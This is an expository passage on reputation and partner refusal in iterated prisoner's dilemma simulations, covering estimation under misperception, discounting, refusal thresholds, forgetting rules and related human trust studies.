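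### Correcting for misread moves

If agents misread each move with probability e, in either direction, they record a cooperation when the partner cooperates and they read the move correctly, or when it defects and they misread it. The expected raw ratio is then

ρ(1−e) + (1−ρ)e = e + ρ(1−2e).

With an error rate of e = 0.1, a partner who cooperates with probability 0.9 appears to cooperate with probability 0.82, and one who cooperates with probability 0.1 appears to cooperate with probability 0.18. Playing more games does not correct this bias, because the observed ratio converges to the wrong value.

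An agent that knows e can undo the distortion by solving for ρ:

estimated ρ = (t−e)/(1−2e).

A ratio of 0.82 becomes (0.82−0.1)/0.8, which is 0.9 again. When the record is short, the result may not fall between 0 and 1. For example, ten cooperations in ten games give 1.125, so the agent should use 1 instead.

Dividing by 0.8 corrects the estimate but also makes its sampling error 1.25 times as large, so Hoeffding's bound requires 289 games instead of 185 for the same accuracy. With e = 0.25 it requires 738, and as e approaches 0.5 the record becomes uninformative.

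The formula works for the raw ratio but not for the rule of succession. After one recorded cooperation, the rule gives 0.67, and the formula with e = 0.1 raises this to 0.71. The estimate should fall instead, because a doubtful observation counts for less than a certain one. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on ρ and misreading included in the likelihood gives 2/3 − e/3 for this record, or 0.63.

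An agent that uses a threshold of 0.5 doesn't need to correct it, because e + ρ(1−2e) is above 0.5 exactly when ρ is. Any other threshold t has to be changed to e + t(1−2e), so 0.3 becomes 0.34 when e is 0.1. With the same e, a recorded cooperation multiplies the odds by 0.82/0.18, about 4.6, instead of 9.

This property of 0.5 does not hold if one kind of mistake is more common than the other. If agents misread 30 percent of cooperations as defections but never the reverse, a partner who cooperates with probability 0.7 has an expected perceived ratio of 0.49 and looks like a defector. When e₁ is the rate of misread cooperations and e₂ the rate of misread defections, the corrected estimate is (t−e₂)/(1−e₁−e₂). As with slips, the modeler has to supply these rates because the record does not show them.

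### Discounting old games

Both formulas give the oldest game in memory the same weight as the latest. Many models of reputation instead let old games fade.

The choice-and-refusal models of the 1990s did this with payoffs. In the model of Ashlock and colleagues, a player's expected payoff from a partner after each interaction is

new expectation = ω × old expectation + (1−ω) × latest payoff,

where ω, the memory weight, was 0.7 in the standard setting. Players expected 3 points from everyone at the start, and the minimum tolerance level was 1.6. For a player that always cooperates, one defection lowers the expectation from 3 to 2.1, and another immediately afterwards lowers it to 1.47, which ends the relationship. With ω = 0.4, a single defection takes it to 1.2, and Ashlock and colleagues indeed observed that cooperators then accepted no defections at all.

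This average does not reflect the number of games played. Mutual cooperation has a payoff of 3, so the expectation stays at 3 however many times the two have cooperated. Two defections in a row therefore lead to refusal whether the partner is new or has cooperated a hundred times. A partner with ρ = 0.9 takes 110 games on average to defect twice in a row, so the rule eventually rejects a partner worth keeping.

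Jøsang and Ismail applied the same idea to counts. Their system multiplies the positive and negative totals by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation, then applies the rule of succession to the updated totals. If λ = 1, every observation keeps its full weight, and if λ = 0, only the latest one counts. The system needs to store only the two totals because they already include the discounting of earlier observations.

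The total weight of the record cannot exceed 1/(1−λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of this limit. The last column follows one of Jøsang and Ismail's test cases, in which 25 positive observations are followed by negative ones.

| Forgetting factor λ | Maximum weight of the record | Long-run average estimate for a partner at 0.9 | Defections needed to push the estimate below 0.5 after 25 cooperations |
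|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.90 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 10 games | 0.83 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 games | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 games | 0.70 | 1 |

An agent that discounts old games detects much sooner that a partner has become less cooperative. If the partner has not changed, the estimate stays too close to 0.5 however many games are played, because the two imaginary games keep their full weight while the real ones lose theirs. At λ = 0.5, the latest game outweighs all the earlier ones combined, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never reaches 1. An agent that checks only whether the estimate is above 0.5 is then relying on the partner's last move alone, so it misjudges a partner that cooperates with probability 0.9 in 10 percent of cases, the same error rate as after one game.

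ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, work out when this trade is worthwhile. They give the example of five good outcomes followed by a bad one. Without discounting, the estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5. Which reaction is better depends on whether the partner can change, and they state plainly that discounting is wrong for a partner with a single, unchanging probability. They also show that discounting puts a ceiling on certainty. (They equate a factor of 0.9 with eight observations, but their own formula gives ten.)

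To study partners that do change, they assumed that a partner switches between four hidden states, in which it behaves well with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0. After each interaction it stays in its state with probability s and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. They then derived the average squared error of the discounted estimate:

- When s was below 0.5, the error was smallest with almost no discounting. The partner changed so often that its recent moves said little about its next one, and its long-run average was the better guide.
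- When s was above 0.5, recent moves became informative. A low factor based the estimate on too few games, and a factor close to 1 blurred the states together.
- When s was above 0.9, the error depended heavily on choosing the right factor.
- When s was exactly 1, the partner never changed, and the error vanished as the factor approached 1.

Discounting therefore helps with partners that change occasionally. When s = 0.25, the partner's next state is independent of its present one, so it is indistinguishable from an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability of 0.5, even though it keeps switching.

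Old information can undermine cooperation when players change their behavior. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillatory cooperation prevalence emerges from misperception*, placed players on a grid where each could copy a neighbor's recent rate of cooperation if the neighbor seemed to earn more. They measured that rate over a sliding window of the neighbor's last M rounds, weighting those rounds equally and ignoring older ones. Players always knew their neighbors' moves but learned their neighbors' payoffs only with probability p. With M = 100 and complete information, cooperation held steady above 80 percent. With p = 0.2, it rose and fell in waves. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines partly to outdated payoff records. A neighbor that had switched to defection still showed the high payoffs it had earned while cooperating, so other players imitated it.

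*A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) gives a rule of thumb for choosing the discount factor for past observations. The system it describes lets devices that pass on each other's messages identify the ones that misbehave. If behavior is stable over about m observations, the factor should be 1 − 1/m, so m = 10 gives 0.9 and m = 30 gives 0.97. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that nobody says how to estimate m. A fixed-probability agent's behavior never changes, so m is limited only by the length of the record. The factor should then be 1, because any discounting throws away good data.

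Buchegger and Le Boudec also let records fade while two devices have no contact, so that an excluded device can redeem itself. They multiply both parameters of the Beta distribution by the same factor, which leaves the mean unchanged and only gives later observations more influence. By contrast, the estimate from the rule of succession drifts back toward 0.5 if c and d shrink while the two imaginary games stay. A partner that defected in both of its games starts at 0.25. If the counts shrink by a tenth at every missed meeting, its estimate passes 0.3 after four of them, and an agent with a threshold of 0.3 will play it again. Fading alone never persuades an agent with a threshold of 0.5 to do so, because the estimate approaches 0.5 without reaching it.

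## Setting the rule for refusing a partner

In the models, an agent refuses a partner whose perceived cooperation ratio t is at or below a threshold α. Cetin and Bingol set α at 0.5 and let agents apply it after a single game, as do Cinar and Bingol. Görkem and Bingol make α adjustable and add a tolerance β, the number of games an agent must play with a partner before it may refuse that partner. They regard both as measures of optimism, since a low α or a high β gives a partner the benefit of the doubt.

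The rule also determines how much evidence an agent collects, because the agent plays no more games with a partner it has refused. The probabilities and payoffs below are original calculations from the model's rules, not published simulation results, unless a study is named. The calculations assume that agents use the rule of succession, never forget a partner and get no information from others.

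### Why wrong refusals last

Suppose a cooperator (ρ = 0.9) meets a defector (ρ = 0.1) that happens to cooperate in their first game. The cooperator's estimate rises to 0.67, so it accepts the next game. If the defector then defects, which has probability 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the cooperator refuses from then on. On average, the cooperator plays only 1.25 more games with the defector before refusing.

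If the partner is another cooperator but happens to defect in the first game, as one in ten will, the estimate falls to 0.33 and the agent refuses to play it again. More games would almost certainly correct the estimate, but refusal prevents them, so it stays at 0.33 for the rest of the run. The partner's record of the agent also stops changing, because the two no longer play each other.

Wrongly refusing a cooperator is a worse mistake than wrongly accepting a defector, and it lasts longer. A cooperator that accepts a defector averages 0.41 points a game, slightly more than the 0 it gets from a cancelled game, although the defector gets 4.41. A cooperator that refuses another cooperator loses 2.89 points at every later meeting, so if the pair would have met 29 more times, each loses about 84 points.

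### How often cooperators lose each other

With a threshold of 0.5, an agent accepts a known partner only while the partner's cooperations outnumber its defections. The lead c−d follows a random walk that starts at 0 and, in each game, rises by 1 with probability ρ or falls by 1 with probability 1−ρ. The agent accepts the first game because the partner is a stranger, and refuses the partner once the lead is 0 or below after a game.

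Let x be the probability that the lead ever falls one step below its present value. Either it falls in the next game, or it first rises by one step and then has to fall by two. So

x = (1−ρ) + ρx².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and (1−ρ)/ρ. The second is the right one for a cooperator, because its lead tends to grow and may never fall back. The agent refuses a cooperator that defects in the first game, which has probability 1−ρ, or one that cooperates in the first game and later loses its lead, which has probability ρ × (1−ρ)/ρ = 1−ρ. The total probability of refusing a cooperator is therefore 2(1−ρ).

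Two cooperators keep playing only if neither ever refuses the other. Their moves are independent, so the probability of this is (2ρ−1)².

| Cooperation probability of both agents | Chance that one eventually refuses the other, seen from one side | Chance that the pair lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.55 | 90% | 1% |

These error rates are far higher than those of the estimate itself. If an agent played nine games before judging a partner with ρ = 0.9, it would misclassify the partner about once in a thousand cases. An agent that judges after every game has many chances to misclassify the partner, and a single error ends the relationship. Of the 20 percent of agents that wrongly refuse such a partner, half do so after the first game and nearly all the rest after the second.

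In the first generation of Cetin and Bingol's simulations, agents' cooperation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited memory and enough time, an agent in this generation would refuse every defector and, on average, half of the cooperators. Since half of the agents are defectors, it would refuse three quarters of the population. Cetin and Bingol describe the result for agents with large memories as isolation.

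Cinar and Bingol observed wrong refusals directly. Among cooperators that relied on their own records, these errors were most frequent when memory could hold about 60 percent of the population. They had expected more memory to help, but the cooperators' payoff ratio, φ, stopped rising between memory ratios of about 0.55 and 0.7, and they use the errors to explain why.

### A second chance at a threshold of 0.3

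Lowering α to 0.3 changes the opening games most. A first defection leaves t at 0.33, so the agent plays again, and it refuses a third game only if the partner defects again, which brings t to 0.25. A cooperator with ρ = 0.9 defects in both games one time in a hundred. Later refusals are rarer still, because the partner must defect four times against one cooperation, or six against two. Overall, the agent has a 1.0 percent chance of ever refusing such a partner, and 98 percent of cooperator pairs last. For ρ = 0.75, the chance of refusal falls from 50 to 7 percent.

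The drawback of a lower threshold is that defectors get more games. A defector with ρ = 0.1 gets 1.1 games on average from a cooperator with a threshold of 0.5, and 2.9 from one with a threshold of 0.3.

### How φ hides the loss

Consider 100 agents, half of them defectors, with full memory and 30 meetings per pair. Both types refuse partners they perceive as defectors, as in Cinar and Bingol's model.

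With pure types, a cooperator earns 3 points in each of its 30 games with each of the 49 other cooperators, for a total of 4,410. When cooperators cooperate with probability 0.9, defectors cooperate with probability 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5, two cooperators play only 19.8 of their 30 games on average, and each earns an average of 2.89 points per game. A cooperator then earns 2,800 points from other cooperators and another 23 from defectors.

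| Agents and threshold | Cooperators | Defectors | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure types, 0.5 | 4,410 | 299 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 | 2,822 | 309 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, 0.3 | 4,227 | 769 | 1.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, nobody refuses | 4,863 | 8,511 | 0.73 |

Replacing pure types with agents that cooperate with a fixed probability lowers cooperators' payoff by more than a third but barely changes φ. Wrong refusals account for about 1,450 points of the loss, and occasional defections among cooperators account for only about 160.

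When the two types are equally common, φ equals 2/(1 + D/C), where C and D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. When defectors earn very little, even a large fall in C changes φ only slightly. If the cooperators' 2,822 points halved again, φ would still be 1.64.

The ratio φ also ranks the two thresholds in the wrong order for cooperators. They earn 50% more at 0.3 than at 0.5, but φ is lower at 0.3 because the defectors' payoff, which starts much lower, rises by a larger factor. The cooperators' payoff alone is not a sufficient guide either. It is highest when nobody refuses a partner, because a game with a defector is worth slightly more than no game, but defectors then earn far more and would take over any population in which more successful agents reproduce more. Reporting each type's average payoff beside φ avoids both problems.

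### The threshold sweep with ample memory

Görkem and Bingol varied the threshold in a population with the same two types. In their model, only cooperators refuse partners, which makes φ lower than in Cinar and Bingol's model, so values from the two studies are not comparable.

When memory could hold at least 60 percent of the population, φ was highest at α = 0.3 and collapsed at 0.7 and above. Repeating the earlier calculation with defectors accepting every game explains this.

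| Threshold α | Chance that an agent eventually refuses a cooperator | Games a defector gets from each cooperator | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 4,358 | 3,161 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 2.9 | 4,227 | 2,534 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 1.3 | 3,431 | 2,178 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.1 | 2,823 | 2,144 | 1.14 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 1.0 | 162 | 2,117 | 0.14 |

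The best threshold, 0.3, matches the one Görkem and Bingol found by simulation. Below 0.3, cooperators already make almost no wrong refusals, so lowering the threshold further mainly gives defectors more games. Above 0.3, cooperators start to refuse partners after a single defection in the first game, and they lose far more from this than they save by avoiding defectors.

This time φ ranks 0.3 above 0.5, the opposite of its ranking when defectors also refuse. The cooperators' payoffs are practically the same in both versions. The difference comes from the 1,896 points each defector now earns from other defectors at every threshold. These raise the defectors' base payoff, so the extra points a lenient cooperator gives away matter less. Whether a study lets defectors refuse can therefore change which threshold it recommends.

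The collapse at 0.7 is a matter of arithmetic. After n cooperations in n games, the rule of succession gives (n+1)/(n+2), which is above α only if

n > (2α−1)/(1−α).

A partner must cooperate twice in a row to pass at α = 0.7, four times at 0.8 and nine times at 0.9. An agent that judges after one game therefore refuses all its partners before any of them can pass, which leaves cooperators with almost no income.

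Two features of the set-up favor a threshold of 0.3. The first is that nobody in this population has a ρ between 0.1 and 0.9. In the long run, an agent accepts most partners whose ρ is above its threshold. If the population were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.3 would therefore admit many agents between 0.3 and 0.5, all of which count as defectors. An agent at 0.9 would earn 1.34 points a game from a partner at 0.4, and the partner would earn 3.84.

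The length of the run also matters. If each pair meets exactly five times, a threshold of 0.5 gives a φ of 0.99, compared with 0.92 at 0.3. At ten meetings the two are nearly equal, at 1.07 and 1.08. Giving a partner a second chance is worthwhile only if enough meetings remain to benefit from keeping that partner.

A low threshold also becomes more permissive as a record grows. After ten cooperations, a partner can defect 24 times in a row before an agent with a threshold of 0.3 refuses it, compared with nine at 0.5. That hardly matters with a fixed-probability partner, but a partner that knows the threshold could exploit it.

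### Trial games before judgement

The other way to be lenient is to postpone the judgement. Görkem and Bingol tried tolerances of 1 to 3 and found that cooperators benefited from playing extra games before judging when memory was ample. They also found a trade-off between the two settings, in that leniency in one reduces the need for leniency in the other. Calculations for the same population show how this works:

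| Threshold α | Tolerance β | Chance that an agent eventually refuses a cooperator | Games a defector gets from each cooperator | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 1.1 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.6% | 3.0 | 1.21 |
| 0.3 | 1 or 2 | 1.0% | 2.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.1% | 3.9 | 1.22 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a second trial game brings no benefit. A partner that defects and then cooperates has t = 0.5, so the agent still refuses it. The same cooperators pass after two games as would have passed without the tolerance, and the only effect is an extra game for every defector. A third game breaks the tie and removes most of the wrong refusals.

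At a threshold of 0.3, a tolerance of 2 is redundant because the threshold already allows a second game after a first defection. A tolerance of 3 prevents the few remaining mistakes but does more harm than good, because every defector gets a third game.

A threshold of 0.3 without tolerance does better than a threshold of 0.5 with three trial games, although defectors get about three games in both cases. Under the 0.5 threshold, a partner that cooperates twice and defects once passes the trial, but a defection in the next game ends the relationship. The 0.3 threshold still allows for some bad luck after the opening games.

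Tolerance can make a threshold usable when it would otherwise be too strict. With α = 0.7 and β = 2, a partner that cooperates in the first two games reaches a ratio of 0.75 and passes. It must then also cooperate in the third and fourth games, since a defection in either lowers its ratio to 0.67 or below. Even a partner with ρ = 0.9 cooperates four times in a row only 66 percent of the time.

In Görkem and Bingol's control with pure types, trial games brought cooperators no gain, which supports the misjudgement explanation. The value of tolerance also depends on memory size, and extra games with defectors can do more harm when memory is short.

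Optimism of this kind concerns an agent's own experience, and it does not imply that the agent should be lenient about other agents' reports. In Cinar and Bingol's simulations, among the cooperators that used reports, those that trusted the best report about a stranger did worst.

### The hot stove effect

Organization researchers and psychologists call the same asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that a learner who repeats what has worked develops a bias against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel alternatives, and it can look like risk aversion or resistance to change even if the learner has no such preference.

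*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur without complete avoidance. In its example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up below zero, because later draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. In expectation, an initial average of 1 shrinks to 1/6 after ten more draws, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one.

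Denrell notes that this bias disappears as the samples grow, but with refusal it persists because sampling stops altogether. At a threshold of 0.5, 10 percent of the agents that meet a cooperator with ρ = 0.9 stop at an estimate of 0.33 and another 10 percent stop at 0.5. The other 80 percent eventually reach 0.9, so the average estimate settles at 0.80 rather than 0.9.

Denrell's results for Bayesian learners suggest that a better formula would not solve the agents' problem. He proves that these learners' beliefs are correct on average across everything they might be learning about. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed and good early results lead learners to sample more, most still end up with an estimate that is too low. In simulations with the same sampling policy as above, 53.4 percent of learners had estimates that were too low, and the share rose to 57.7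 percent when payoffs were noisier. Positive beliefs were less common but more extreme, because they rested on more evidence.

The population with evenly spread cooperation probabilities shows this clearly. The rule of succession is the correct Bayesian estimate there, and the average estimate equals the true average of 0.5 throughout the run. Yet in the long run three quarters of the estimates are at or below 0.5 and have led to refusal. Each refusal is reasonable given the record behind it, but cooperators lose so much because the rule is based only on the next game and leaves out the value of the information that game would provide.

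One remedy is to ignore the estimate occasionally. In the reinforcement-learning model of *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, learners were most prone to avoid a good but risky option when they gave recent results a lot of weight, almost always chose the option that looked best, or both. The refusal rule is an extreme case of choosing the option that looks best. But random retrials would work slowly. If an agent with a threshold of 0.5 accepted a refused partner in one meeting out of ten, a cooperator that had defected in its first game would need 25 more meetings on average to regain a positive lead, and the run has only 30. Over the run, each defector would get almost three extra games with every cooperator.

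### Do people make the same mistake?

Denrell applied the idea to impressions of other people in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). People are more likely to keep meeting someone they like, so negative first impressions last longer than positive ones. Negative impressions change more easily if the two people meet often for other reasons, such as working or living close together. Denrell offers this as an explanation for why people judge those outside their own group more harshly. The models leave out meetings that happen for other reasons, since an agent observes a partner only by agreeing to play.

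Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning's *Why So Cynical?* (2010) tested the role of one-sided feedback in a trust game. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one with money. Some got feedback about a person's behavior only if they had trusted that person, as in the refusal models. Others were told how every person would have behaved, and a further group got no feedback.

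According to PsyBlog's summary of the experiment, *The Trust Gap*, the 120 participants judged 56 videos and expected 52 percent of the people in them to share the money, but 80 percent did. Those who received feedback in every case raised their estimate to 71 percent. The study's abstract describes them as less cynical than the other two groups.

In the experiment, one-sided feedback left existing pessimism largely uncorrected but did not create it, since people without any feedback were pessimistic too. The simulated agents, by contrast, start by accepting every stranger and become too pessimistic only through their own refusals. Fetchenhauer and colleagues, whose work Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* summarizes, also discuss the possibility that people underestimate others as a precaution, because they lose out when they trust the wrong person. In the simulations,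 that precaution would have no purpose for cooperators, who lose nothing by playing a defector.

People also trust more than their pessimism would suggest. In two studies reported in *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer found that participants expected 45 and 59 percent of partners to return money, while 79 and 90 percent did. Given those expectations and the participants' stated attitudes to risk, only 30 percent should have trusted their partner, but 64 and 56 percent did. Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm against questioning a stranger's character. Such a norm works like a low threshold, because it leads people to play games they would refuse based on their estimates, and so to collect evidence that could correct those estimates.

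This leniency may not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers used similar payoffs in a game with simultaneous moves, only 31 and 36 percent of students cooperated, compared with 63 and 56 percent who trusted in the sequential version. The simultaneous game was not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a cooperator earned no more than cooperating.

Estadieu and Langer (2026) extend the argument to public life in *When distrust is misplaced, social and democratic bonds weaken*, a comment that offers no new measurements. They argue that unjustified distrust makes people less willing to deal with those they distrust, which removes the chance to revise the judgement and makes it harder for the other side to improve its image. They add that other people may take an expression of distrust as evidence and repeat it, a risk that also applies to agents that share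 their estimates.

### When forgiveness pays

A strategy that can react to its partner can recover from a mistake in another way. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) compared 26 simple strategies in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players in their game take turns, and each move has a small probability of going wrong. After a partner defects, Grim defects forever, while Forgiver defects once and then tries to cooperate again, whatever the partner has done since.

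With a 5 percent error rate and a benefit of cooperation three times its cost, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each over 100 rounds, while two Grim players earned 28.1 each. Zagorsky and colleagues also let the strategies compete from 10,000 random starting mixtures. The population settled into a cooperative mixture led by Forgiver in 77 percent of cases, Grim took over in 18 percent, and "always defect" took over in 5 percent. When the benefit was twice the cost, Forgiver's share of the outcomes fell to 33 percent and Grim's rose to 52 percent.

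A refusal threshold of 0.5 without tolerance resembles Grim because one early defection ends the relationship, although the agent leaves the game instead of retaliating. Whether or not agents can refuse partners, the case for leniency depends on the value of future cooperation. In the game with refusal, that value rises with the number of meetings per pair, and a threshold of 0.3 starts to do better than 0.5 at about ten meetings.

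Denrell and March find that learners are less biased against alternatives that disappoint at first when they learn more slowly or less precisely, or recall past results less reliably, but that they also stay longer with alternatives that really are poor. A tolerance of three games slows learning in this sense. Limited memory makes recall less reliable. An agent that deletes its record of a partner it wrongly refused will treat that partner as a stranger and play it again, but it will do the same with every defector it forgets.

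## Choosing which partners to remember

In the last section, agents never lost a record. An agent that can keep records on only M partners has to delete a record whenever its memory is full and it plays somebody new. It loses all its counts for that partner, which becomes a stranger again.

Cinar and Bingol point out that forgetting is one-sided. If two agents have played and the first later deletes its record of the second, the second still remembers the first. A game needs the consent of both agents, so a defector that one agent has forgotten still can't play the agents that remember it.

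Agents accept strangers, so an agent that deletes a defector's record will accept that defector again. It would accept a cooperator with or without a record, so among pure types, a record of a cooperator never changes a decision.

### The five rules of the 2014 study

Çetin and Bingol compared five forgetting rules. In each simulation, all agents used the same one.

| Rule | Record that the agent deletes |
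|---|---|
| Forget cooperators | A random cooperator |
| Forget defectors | A random defector |
| Forget at random | Any record, all equally likely |
| Forget with equal probability | A coin toss decides the type, then a random record of that type |
| Forget the majority | A random record of the type that is more common in the population |

Each rule has a boundary on a plane with the memory ratio μ on one axis and the share of defectors δ on the other. On the boundary, cooperators and defectors earn the same on average. Inside it, cooperators earn more, so a larger area means a better rule. Forgetting cooperators gave the largest area and forgetting defectors the smallest, with the other three rules in between.

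A rough calculation from the model's rules shows why the rules differ so much. Take 100 pure types, half of them defectors, in a long run. A cooperator earns 3 points at half of its meetings, or 1.5 per meeting. Let u be the share of defectors that an agent has no record of at any given time. A defector then earns 5u on average when it meets a cooperator and, if defectors forget one another independently, u² when it meets another defector. The two types earn the same when

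2.5u + 0.5u² = 1.5,

which gives u = 0.54. Cooperators come out ahead once each agent remembers more than about 46 percent of the defectors, or 23 of the 50.

If agents forget cooperators first, nearly every slot holds a defector, so 23 slots are enough. If they forget at random, they remember all partners equally often and need about 45 slots to have 23 defectors among them. If they forget defectors first, the 49 other cooperators take up 49 slots before any defector can stay in memory, so an agent needs about 72 slots. Shorter runs require more memory, because every defector gets a first game with everyone under all three rules.

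Çetin and Bingol expected forgetting the majority to do better than it did, since it reserves memory for whichever type is scarcer. It does the same as forgetting cooperators when defectors are the minority, but when defectors are the majority, it deletes the records agents need to refuse to play with them. (Their text matches the two halves of the plot to the opposite rules, apparently by mistake.) Forgetting at random has a milder version of the same problem, because when most agents defect, most records are of defectors and a random deletion usually removes one. The coin toss deletes a defector's record only half the time, so it does better than random forgetting when defectors are the majority and worse when they are the minority.

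### What fixed probabilities change

Cinar and Bingol repeated the comparison for three of the rules in a population of agents that cooperate with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Agents that relied only on their own records reached a payoff ratio φ of 1 at a memory ratio of about 0.3 if they forgot cooperators first. They needed more than 0.5 if they forgot at random or forgot defectors first. The best rule is the same as for pure types, but agents using it needed somewhat more memory than the 0.23 calculated above.

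Records of cooperators are now useful, though. Suppose a partner with ρ = 0.9 has cooperated in all nine games so far. If it defects in the tenth, its perceived cooperation ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.83 and the agent keeps playing it. If the agent had deleted the record before the tenth game, the new record would contain only the defection, the ratio would be 0.33, and the agent would refuse to play it.

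An agent that forgets cooperators first repeatedly puts its good partners through this first-game test. A partner with ρ = 0.9 fails it one time in ten. The agent then records that partner as a defector, and it deletes records of perceived defectors only when it has no perceived cooperators left to delete. Good partners wrongly recorded as defectors therefore build up in its memory.

Görkem and Bingol counted the result in the memories of cooperators at the end of their simulations. Each cooperator could store 20 partners out of 100. The agents forgot cooperators first, used a threshold of 0.5, and could ask others about strangers.

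| Average at the end of the run | Tolerance β = 1 | Tolerance β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in memory | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Defectors in memory | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Partners perceived as cooperators | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Partners perceived as defectors | 19.3 | 11.6 |
| Partners not yet judged | 0 | 8.3 |
| Times a cooperator misjudged a cooperator | 35,017 | 6,171 |
| Payoff ratio φ | 0.56 | 1.13 |

With a tolerance of 1, about 7 of the 20 remembered partners are cooperators, but the agent perceives fewer than one of them as a cooperator. At least six of the records it uses to refuse games are therefore wrong. Over the whole run, cooperators meet each other about 36,750 times, which gives 73,500 chances for one cooperator to judge another, and they misjudge each other in nearly half of these.

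A tolerance of 3 reduces the errors to about 8 percent. Partners with one or two games on record have no label yet, so the agent does not refuse them based on its own records. An agent that forgets cooperators first perceives almost nobody as a cooperator, so it has to forget unlabeled partners instead. These are a random mixture of types, and Görkem and Bingol note that the strategy then works much like forgetting at random.

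Forgetting cannot account for all the misjudged cooperators. Without reports from others, a cooperator would enter the list of perceived defectors at about a ninth of a defector's rate but leave it at the same rate as a defector. Balancing these two rates suggests that about 3 of the 20 records would be misjudged cooperators, instead of 6 or more. Cinar and Bingol attribute a drop in φ near the same memory ratio to the recommendations, so part of the improvement from 0.56 to 1.13 probably comes from undoing that drop.

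The best threshold also depends on the forgetting rule when memory is short. Görkem and Bingol found that agents that forget cooperators first did best at α = 0.3, because with a more lenient threshold they misjudge fewer cooperators as defectors. With random forgetting, the best value was close to 0.5, since agents soon forget the cooperators they misjudged and give them another chance. Agents that forgot defectors first could not beat defectors at any threshold when memory held less than half of the population.

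### Letting the rules compete

In all of these simulations, every cooperator in a run used the same forgetting rule. Turker and Bingol (2024), in *Forgiveness Is an Adaptation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory*, mixed the rules in one population and got the opposite ranking. They kept random forgetting and added five rules based on the perceived cooperation ratio or the number of games. Their 2021 preprint describes the design in detail.

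| Rule | Record that the agent deletes |
|---|---|
| Most cooperative first | Highest perceived cooperation ratio |
| Least cooperative first | Lowest perceived cooperation ratio |
| Most unpredictable first | Ratio closest to 0.5 |
| Least played first | Fewest games |
| Most played first | Most games |

The first two rules are more selective versions of forgetting cooperators and forgetting defectors, which pick a partner at random within a type. Deleting unpredictable partners assumes that a cooperation ratio near one half contains no useful information. Deleting the least-played partners keeps the larger and more reliable samples.

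The population had 126 agents, one for each combination of the six rules and the 21 cooperation probabilities from 0 to 1. Agents used a threshold of 0.5 and did not exchange reports. Each run offered every pair 30 games on average, or 236,250 offers in total. Turker and Bingol averaged 50 runs at each of 21 memory ratios from 0 to 1. They calculated φ separately for the cooperators using each rule. For comparison, they ran populations of 126 agents that all used the same rule, with six agents at each probability.

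The results in uniform populations mostly confirmed the earlier studies. Below a memory ratio of 0.75, forgetting the most cooperative partners beat random forgetting, which beat forgetting the least cooperative. Random forgetting overtook forgetting the most cooperative partners at a ratio of about 0.75, and forgetting the least cooperative did so at about 0.9. Forgetting unpredictable partners gave the most consistent results.

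In the mixed population, cooperators that forgot the least cooperative partners had the highest φ at every memory ratio where agents forget. Those that forgot the partners they had played least came second, and those that forgot the most cooperative partners came last. Defectors also did best if they forgot other defectors. The ranking stayed much the same when Turker and Bingol used the older versions of the two main rules or the cooperation probabilities from the 2020 study. A uniform population of 21 agents gave the same results as one of 126, so the number of agents sharing a probability does not explain the reversal either.

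Rules based on the number of games played with a partner behaved like rules based on the partner's perceived cooperation ratio. An agent stops playing with a partner once it perceives that partner as a defector, so perceived defectors have the shortest records and perceived cooperators the longest. Deleting the least-played partners therefore mostly deletes perceived defectors.

The rule for unpredictable partners is probably consistent because of how refusal works. At a threshold of 0.5, the partners an agent refuses have a ratio of either 0.33, after defecting in their first game, or exactly 0.5, after cooperating and defecting equally often. A record with equal counts is as likely to come from a partner with ρ = 0.9 as from one with ρ = 0.1. When agents delete such records first, about half of the second chances go to cooperators. When they delete the lowest ratio first, they start with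 partners that defected in their only game, and only about a fifth of those are cooperators.

### Second chances or simply more games

Turker and Bingol attribute their result to agents being able to play again with cooperators they wrongly refused and then forgot. As evidence, they note that under four of the rules, cooperators did worse when agents remembered everyone than at memory ratios of 0.90 and 0.95.

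Forgetting defectors might also help for a simpler reason. No payoff in the matrix is negative, so agents can't lose points by playing. With fixed probabilities, an agent's expected payoff from a game is positive unless it always cooperates and its partner always defects. Agents that forget defectors play more games, so they would collect more points even if none of the partners they forgot were cooperators.

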